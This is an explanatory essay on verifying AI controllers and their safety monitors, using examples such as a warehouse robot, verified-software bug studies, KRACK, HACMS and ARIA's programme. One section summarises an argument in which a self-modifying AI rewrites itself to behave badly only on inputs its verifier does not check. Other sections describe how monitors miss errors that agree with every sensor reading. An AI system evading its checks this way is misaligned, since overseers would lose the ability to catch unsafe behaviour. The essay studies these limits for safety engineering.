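Lützow and her co-authors tested their bounds on a simulated pendulum that was 5% longer than the model assumed. They fitted 2,400 models, using 50 to 200 recordings for each. Five models covered fewer new cases than a 99% confidence bound required, and up to 24 such failures would have been acceptable.

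The tests also revealed a weakness of reachset conformance. Pendulum models fitted this way covered about 99% of new cases one moment at a time, but couldn't reproduce any of the complete sequences. Similarly, a model might allow the robot to drift left for a whole trip or right for a whole trip, while the real robot drifts left and then right. The model includes each position the robot reaches, but none of its runs matches the whole trip. Such a model can still be used to check a rule about single moments, such as "never enter an occupied aisle", but checking a rule about order, such as "slow down before turning", requires the stricter property that the model can reproduce whole sequences.

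Comparisons with physical machines are more informative than tests on simulated pendulums. In 2020, Daniel Fremont and colleagues compared simulated tests of a self-driving car with tests on a track. If a simulator and a track agreed on 100 randomly chosen scenarios in a row, engineers could be 95% confident that the two would disagree on fewer than about 3 in 100. More recently, Lützow and colleagues compared models with measurements from an industrial robot arm. Models fitted to 200 half-second recordings covered about 98% of new ones, and the guaranteed average was about 97%. But the new recordings came from the same 34 movements as the old ones, so the result is weak evidence about other movements.

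The guarantee requires the recordings to be independent samples from the conditions in which people will use the model. It no longer holds if those conditions change, for example if the owners move the packing benches or polish the floor. Conformance and monitoring therefore work best together, because conformance sets a tolerance from past data and monitoring may detect when the system leaves it.

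### One error in a million steps

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a discount of (1 − ε)ⁿ for an imperfect model, and this discount becomes severe over long runs. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes n = 864,000 steps in a day, so ε must be very small to keep the discount mild.

| Chance of error per step (ε) | (1 − ε)ⁿ over a day | Union bound, 1 − nε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.42 | 0.14 |
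| 1 in 100 million | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| 1.16 in a billion | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The formula assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given* that the model has been right so far. Independent errors satisfy this, as do some dependent errors. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the owners have to use the union bound, which adds the chances and works for any kind of dependence.

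The difference can be large when ε is one in a million. If a fault makes the model wrong all day on one day in a million, the chance of an error-free day is 0.999999. If the errors are spread out so that no day has more than one, the chance is 0.136. But for a target of 0.999, the two bounds require almost the same ε, so the owners gain little by arguing about dependence.

Both bounds are pessimistic because they treat every error as a violation, but many are harmless. A monitor and fallback can make more of them harmless. If ε is one in a million and they safely handle all but one error in 1,000, the rate of uncaught errors is one in a billion and the bound for the day rises above 0.999.

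The owners then need evidence for that one in 1,000. To be 95% confident, they would have to see the monitor deal with about 3,000 errors in a row. At one error per million steps, that would take more than nine years of continuous operation. They could create errors deliberately, for example by loosening a wheel or covering a sensor, but they would have to think of the right ones.

Estimating ε directly is no easier. To support a figure of 1.16 in a billion with 95% confidence, the robot would have to run for about 3,000 days without an error. A hundred robots could do this in a month, if their errors were independent. Reachset conformance also needs a lot of data. For the pendulum, Lützow and colleagues need 500 half-second recordings to guarantee that the model covers 95% of new cases, with less than one chance in a million that the guarantee fails, and about 1,160 to guarantee 98%. By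 the same formula, a model that covers a whole day with probability 0.999 would need about four billion recordings, or 64 years of data.

Redundancy is a more promising way to reach very small failure probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each with probability 1/n, both fail together with probability 1/n². Two sensors that each miss a person once in about 29,000 steps would therefore be enough for the third row of the table, if missed people were the only kind of error. Engineers can measure a miss rate of that size for each sensor. But the calculation requires the sensors to fail independently, and two beams at knee height don't, because both miss a worker on a ladder.

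### Errors that agree with every reading

A monitor reacts when an observation conflicts with the model. For the water tank, a single reading can be enough to show a conflict. The warehouse model uses probabilities and allows both "clear" and "busy" at every observation, so evidence against it has to build up over repeated observations.

Suppose the packing benches are now in the aisle and 20 of the next 40 looks return "busy". If somebody were there at most 20% of the time, as the model assumes, this would happen less than once in 40,000 such series. That is strong enough evidence for the monitor to raise an alarm. But 40 looks take at least 40 minutes, during which the robot keeps entering the aisle.

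The knee-high beam cannot detect the worker on the ladder, however often the system checks it. The beam reads "clear", as the model predicts for an empty aisle, so the first observation that conflicts with the model is the collision. The fake diamond poses the same problem, because the camera shows what the owners expect to see. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state. This helps when the modeller knows what the sensor can miss and includes it in the model, but the owners who defined "occupied" as "standing on the floor" had no variable for a worker on a ladder.

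Adding a different kind of sensor can reveal an error that would otherwise stay hidden. If a ceiling camera detects a person while the beam reads "clear", the monitor can stop the robot without knowing which sensor is right. This can work for a person on a ladder even if the owners never thought of ladders, as long as they chose a camera that can see people at that height and a program that recognises them there.

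Some terms refer to things no sensor could detect. Dalrymple's limit on added harm, for example, depends on what would have happened without the AI controller. Suppose a worker trips while stepping aside for the robot. A camera can record the fall, but not whether the worker would have tripped anyway. The owners could eventually estimate the robot's average effect by comparing injuries on days with and without it, but that average would not help a monitor decide whether to stop the robot now.

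Detection also has to come early enough to prevent the harm. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and checks its model ten times a second may travel 0.2 metres before it finds a problem. If it then needs half a metre to stop, it uses 0.7 metres of the agreed 1 metre. On a floor where braking takes twice the distance, it would use 1.2 metres and could hit somebody even if the monitor worked perfectly.

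Stopping isn't always safe either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Such a robot needs a fallback designed for its current task, and a person who takes over needs enough information, time and authority. Some harms take much longer to appear. If an AI system designs a medicine that damages the liver after six months, every reading in the first five may agree with a model that predicts it is safe, and thousands of people may have taken it by then.

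### An impossibility argument

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that limited checks can never establish that a general, self-modifying AI system will stay safe. In the proof, a verifier examines how the system behaves on a fixed set of inputs. The system then rewrites itself to behave badly on one input outside that set and exactly as before on all the others. The verifier gives the same verdict because the behavior it examines hasn't changed.

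A second theorem covers verifiers that examine a different finite set of inputs at each stage and approve a system whenever all the behaviour they examine is correct. For any such verifier, there is a sequence of modifications that it approves at every stage, even though the system is unsafe throughout.

Both results follow from their assumptions, but the assumptions are strong. There must be infinitely many inputs, the verifier may examine only the system's behaviour and not its program, and whoever constructs the unsafe system must know in advance which inputs the verifier will examine. The system also counts as unsafe if it would misbehave on a single input, even one that never occurs.

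Gumbau Mezquita overlooks what proofs can do in claiming that any verifier that finishes in finite time must be limited in this way, because it can't examine infinitely many inputs. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without examining each one, as the one-line proof about the learned "occupied" predicate did for every possible pair of heights. The paper also relies on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. But the gate in guaranteed-safe AI only has to be right about the programs it approves, and it can reject any program for which nobody has found a proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and correctly notes that the gate will then block some safe actions because their proofs are too complex.

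A controller monitor like the one on the water tank avoids the argument differently, by checking each command when the controller issues it rather than a sample chosen beforehand. If a system misbehaves on only one input, the fault can go unnoticed until that input occurs, but the monitor then rejects the command.

The paper also presents its result as a limit on monitors with a restricted vocabulary, although its formal definition instead restricts which inputs the monitors examine. The limit on vocabulary follows directly from the definition of observability. If two situations produce the same readings and entering is safe in only one of them, a monitor that uses only those readings will either allow a dangerous entry or forbid a safe one. This argument doesn't depend on self-modification, infinitely many inputs or any theory of computation.

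An empty aisle and an aisle with a worker on a ladder are two such situations, because the knee-high beam reads "clear" in both. The owners can let the robot enter whenever the beam reads "clear" and accept some collisions, keep it out altogether, or add a sensor that distinguishes the two. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that whether a particular system ever encounters such situations is an empirical question. The warehouse owners could begin to answer it by counting how often people use ladders.

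## Whether the whole difficulty lies here

Some critics of guaranteed-safe AI suspect that all the hard work, like counting ladders, takes no mathematics. They think the provers and computers will work correctly, and people will get hurt only because a word such as "occupied" didn't cover somebody.

Nobody has run a guaranteed-safe AI system long enough to find out. But engineers have been proving ordinary software correct for decades, and others have then searched that software for faults or attacked it, so there is a record of how proofs fail.

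A safety guarantee can fail in at least four different ways. Binding fails when a term picks out the wrong real situations, as "on ground" did at Warsaw. A model can omit a state the world can get into, as a model of memory without electric charge omits the leak behind Rowhammer. A requirement can be wrong even when its terms are all well bound, for instance if the warehouse's owners forbid collisions but forget to forbid parking in front of a fire exit. And if the proof tool is faulty, there may be no proof.

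### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs with machine-checked proofs. Each program keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent even if messages get lost or a machine crashes. In more than eight months of testing and reading code, the researchers found 16 bugs.

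They sort the bugs by component. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the disk and the network. Two were in specifications and three in the tools that ran the proofs. Sorting the same bugs by what went wrong gives a different result, although a few could arguably go in another row.

| What went wrong | Bugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted state | 9 | A message arrives twice; a crash interrupts a write to disk; memory runs out |
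| Binding | 2 | One request counts as several; a file that won't open counts as absent |
| Wrong requirement | 2 | Nothing forbids carrying out a request twice; a test can never fail |
| Faulty proof tool | 3 | The prover crashes, and the crash passes for success |

The omitted states are mostly ordinary facts about computers. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the program used a network protocol that can lose or repeat messages. Fonseca and colleagues built a case in which one user posts a request and a second user sees it and replies. The network then delivers an old message again, which overwrites the request. A third user sees the reply but not the request, which the proof was supposed to rule out. In Verdi, the verified code itself crashed when a server ran out of memory trying to list more than 500,000 missing entries. The proof didn't cover how much memory the list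 would take.

The two failures of binding were both in Verdi. When a server restarted, it tried to open a saved snapshot of its data, and if it couldn't, it proceeded as if no snapshot existed. But opening a file can also fail because too many others are open. In that case, the server answered as though nothing had happened before the crash. The valve light at Three Mile Island involved the same mistake of using one easily detected condition to stand in for another. In the other bug, Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, so a client who put a line break in the right place could make the server carry out several commands from a single request.

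In the sense used for the robot, binding therefore accounts for two of the 16 bugs. Critics who use the word for any mismatch between a model and its surroundings can count 11. They would be right that most of the trouble lay in a few hundred lines of code at the edge of each verified program, but better models can fix most of it. Engineers already know that networks repeat messages, for example, and Fonseca and colleagues wrote a testing kit that, among other things, repeats them on purpose. The kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

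Binding would probably cause a larger share of failures in guaranteed-safe AI than in software whose specifications use words such as "message" and "file". Those words refer to things inside a computer, where binding is about as easy as it gets.

IronFleet's specification omitted a different sort of requirement, that the server carry out each request only once. The server did so anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues switched that feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. A bank that relied on the proof could have paid the same bill twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and didn't consider it a bug because, as they understand it, the property they had set out to prove doesn't include this guarantee.

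The most alarming combination of faults was in IronFleet's proof tools. The prover couldn't start because somebody had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. The verifier then printed a message reporting no errors, then another reporting that the prover had failed. The build tool read only the first message, so it would have passed any program, including one that asserted something false. Even here, the part of the verifier that does the logical reasoning was not at fault.

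None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although the researchers looked specifically for bugs there. The issue trackers of four unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs from a single year. Those systems are much bigger and have far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the absence of protocol bugs is still good evidence that the proofs worked. Fonseca and colleagues attribute it to redundancy, since a verified component can fail only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier.

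That protection is weaker when both mistakes have the same cause. Programmers who forget that the moon reflects radar will leave it out of both the program and the specification.

### A counter that neither proof covered

WPA2 is a standard that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on it called KRACK. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef 2017) points out that until then, the only attack anyone had found in over a decade was guessing passwords, and that researchers had proved both of WPA2's main parts secure.

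One part is a four-message handshake in which a laptop and an access point agree on a secret key. The other part encrypts each data packet by combining it with a string of bits calculated from the key and a packet counter. The string must never repeat. Suppose it is 1010 for two packets, 0110 and 0011. Adding the string bit by bit, without carrying, gives the encrypted packets 1100 and 1001. An eavesdropper who adds these together in the same way gets 0101, which is also the sum of the two original packets. If the eavesdropper can guess the first packet, adding it to 0101 gives the second without needing the key.

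When the laptop receives the third message of the handshake, it installs the key and sets the packet counter to zero. If the access point receives no reply, it sends the message again. An attacker can block the reply so that the laptop reinstalls the same key, which resets the counter and makes the strings repeat.

The 2005 handshake proof showed that the key stays secret, and *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, finds no fault in it. The encryption proofs showed that the data are safe as long as the counter never repeats a value. The failure came from an omitted state, because the handshake proof did not model how installing the key affected the counter. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* also notes that researchers had verified only parts of the protocol.

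People could have found this mistake without examining the physical world, because both parts were in the same written standard, but nobody had written a proof about the two together. The blog post attributes this gap to the number of cases people would have had to analyse, and calls for machines to take over the work. A reader replied that the combined proof would have been easy if the standards body had asked for one. On either account, more formal reasoning would have helped, which counts against the idea that binding is the whole difficulty.

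### Attackers with the source code

Proofs have also held up under attack. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build vehicles that hackers can't take over. Fisher had led the project, so the account isn't neutral, but professional attackers did the testing.

The attackers first had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer. The researchers then replaced the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved, among other things, that the quadcopter drops any message without valid credentials. The attackers had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and couldn't get in.

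In the next phase, the quadcopter ran seL4, a verified microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. seL4 kept security-critical software in one partition and an unverified camera application in another. Boeing set up a helicopter large enough for two pilots in a similar way. The attackers started with full control of the unverified partition. They wrecked the camera application while the quadcopter was flying but never got out of the partition or affected the flight.

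Six weeks without a break-in is strong evidence of security, because six weeks had been enough to break into every vehicle before the changes. The result doesn't show that nobody could ever break in.

The verified compiler CompCert, which translates programs into machine instructions, has a comparable record. Researchers who fed random programs to various compilers found 325 bugs. CompCert had a few, some in its then-unverified front end and some in its model of the hardware. In about six processor-years of testing, the researchers found none of the middle-section errors that they found in every other compiler. CompCert's developers have since verified the front end, but more proof could not have shown whether the hardware model matched real chips.

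HACMS succeeded with properties that are easy to tie to physical reality. The proofs were about messages, memory and partitions. The attackers could not touch the vehicles, and the researchers assumed that the hardware was correct. Because jamming can block a radio signal, they promised only that a valid message would reach the motor controller if the quadcopter received it.

Software later added to the helicopter came closer to the physical world. It determines when the helicopter is on the ground, and it was proved correct. The proof shows that the program follows its specification, but the A320's logic also worked as designed. Only experience with real landings can show whether the specification fits every landing.

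### A false premise in mathematics

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies name no algorithms and withhold their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected.

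This is a different kind of failure. Cryptographic proofs usually assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. If the problem turns out to be easier, the proof is still valid, but one of its premises, a claim about numbers, is false. "Key" and "message" still refer to the right strings of digits, the model isn't missing any states, and the requirement is what everybody wanted. Without the names of the algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether the new weaknesses are in such a problem or in the way a particular scheme uses it, but no sensor could have detected either kind.

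Guaranteed-safe AI relies on premises like this wherever it uses cryptography. For example, anyone who could calculate a tamper-resistant device's private key could build another device that impersonates it. So it is not literally true that the whole difficulty lies in binding, although many more of the recorded failures occurred at the edges of models than in the underlying mathematics.

### Networks too large to reason about

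Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, has maintained a software-testing library with about a million users. He distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. He sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between them, so binding specifications to reality is only part of his complaint.

Hatfield-Dodds starts with the size of neural networks. Even a very small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the parameters as exact real numbers makes the problem easier, but computers round numbers, so he considers conclusions about the exact version irrelevant.

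Rounding can make a robot act unsafely even when its safety proof is correct for exact arithmetic. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to a number x, later subtracts it, and reports the aisle as occupied if the result is above 0. In exact arithmetic the result is x, so x = 1 means "occupied". But standard 32-bit floating-point numbers don't include 16,777,217. The computer rounds it to 16,777,216, the result is 0, and the network reports the aisle as clear, so the robot drives in.

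The gate in guaranteed-safe AI can sometimes avoid the problem. The monitor on the water tank compares a commanded flow with a limit, regardless of what sort of network issued the command. This works if simple arithmetic can settle whether the command is safe, but not if the verifier also has to analyze a network, such as one trained to determine what counts as occupied. If the verifier has to cover every scan the sensor might produce, it must bound the network's output for all of them. Learning a term from data therefore spares people from defining it but makes the calculation much harder.

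Hatfield-Dodds also objects that much of reality is unknown. He estimates that proving that a DNA synthesiser's products are safe for humans would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. This is mainly a problem of fidelity. People would agree fairly well about whether a given patient had been poisoned, but nobody can predict which of countless new molecules would be poisonous.

### What people meant to ask for

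Lahiri (2026) says in *Intent Formalization* that the central bottleneck is checking whether a specification matches what the user wanted. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, is writing about ordinary software, which AI systems now produce faster than people can review.

A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 has two reasonable readings. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. An AI system that picks the wrong reading can write a program and a specification that agree, and a proof will confirm that the program meets the specification. The redundancy that protected the distributed systems is lost because both mistakes come from the same misreading.

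Only users can say what they meant, but a computer can help expose bad specifications. Lahiri tests specifications against examples of correct behaviour. A specification is sound if it accepts all the examples, and complete to the extent that it rejects altered examples with wrong answers. An unsound specification is like a predicate that raises false alarms, and an incomplete one is like a predicate that makes false-safe errors.

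One of Lahiri's cases is a specification for finding the elements two lists share. It required everything in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". The corrected version also requires every shared element to be in the result. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3]. Four wrong answers show how the two specifications differ.

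| Wrong answer | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

The original specification catches two wrong answers out of four, and a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Automated tests revealed the flaw after the experts had missed it.

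Lahiri and colleagues have also built a tool that generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which they give different outputs, and asks the user whether a proposed output is correct. In a small study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with the tool and 40% without it. This is the same idea as searching for aisles that two versions of a learned predicate classify differently.

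These methods carry over only partly to physical safety. A developer looking at the list 2, 3 sees the program's whole output, but a warehouse owner judging a record of an aisle sees only what the record includes. The entry "knee-high beam: clear" would be the same whether or not a worker was on a ladder there. Tests like Lahiri's could remind the owners of the fire exit, because the model already includes the robot's position, but they couldn't reveal a person the model can't describe.

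### Proofs that take a day

For most of the field's history, there was a good case that proof was the bottleneck. According to Fisher and colleagues, seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and took two person-years to design and write. Proving it correct took another 11 person-years, and the same team spent nine more improving its methods and tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long. At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, a full proof for the quadcopter's 80,000 lines would have taken 88 person-years. The researchers proved narrower properties instead, partly by writing the code in languages that rule out some mistakes.

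AI systems have changed this very quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (October 2026) reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the models found the proof on 18 October and that a version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, existed the next day.

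The same month, OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured lower limit on the time needed to solve a standard type of logic problem. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a Lean proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many theorems about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis and no longer have that support. This is another mathematical premise that turned out to be false, and it was refuted using the same technology that makes proofs easy to produce.

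Proofs that are quick to produce should also reduce the number of omitted states in software. A team that can get a proof within a day has less reason to leave the shim layer unverified, or to verify a handshake and an encryption scheme separately but not together.

But both of the October results began with an exact statement that mathematicians already agreed on. Nobody has a comparable statement for "the robot harms no one", and a faster prover doesn't supply one. The critics' claim has therefore become more accurate, because binding is as hard as it was while the other main obstacle is disappearing for many systems. Very large networks are the most obvious exception, because the mathematical statement about them may be exact but too big for any verifier.

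### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has changed its plans in response to the same progress. In 2024 it set out to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gate.

Dalrymple told ARIA in November 2025 that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the teams applying to develop specialised machine learning. When a colleague suggested stopping the selection, he agreed. He proposed a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration of the programme's tools. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that used to travel on dedicated wires, and AI is giving more people the skill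 to attack these systems.

ARIA then dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. According to its programme page, AI had advanced faster than projected, which had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. The programme had meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat, but this protects people less if anyone can get a dangerous model and use it without those safeguards. Projects from the first round continued to their planned end. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to build a model of them, which is the kind of work that binding requires.

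Ammann, who took over as director, adds a political reason in a May 2026 thesis, namely that a timely international agreement on verified gates had become less likely. Ammann puts cybersecurity first because the need is urgent and HACMS had shown in principle that verified components can withstand attack on real vehicles. ARIA has invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to test such systems as an adversary would. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the funding for building and verifying as open on a rolling basis.

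These reasons point to an obstacle outside the mathematics, and none of them concerns binding. The change is not an admission that the programme could not handle words like "harm", since its list of possible applications still includes medical devices and robots that work around people. Hatfield-Dodds similarly doubts that explicit, verified software can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, people will go on using unverified systems however good the proofs and bindings become.

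A survey of formal-methods researchers by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving, published in June 2026, is also part of this turn towards security. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. That infrastructure is mostly software and hardware, and "valid credentials" is far easier to tie to physical reality than "harm". If AI-written proofs produce a firewall that survives determined attack, that will be good evidence about the proofs, but very little evidence about whether anyone can tie terms like "harm" to physical reality.

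Ammann is more cautious about models of epidemics, climates and economies, where the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. She suggests that verification in these areas may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, which is close to what Smith recommended in 1985. Because she expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions, the programme is also funding tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such a tool might show the warehouse's owners the case of a person on a ladder, but they would still have to decide whether the specification should cover that person.
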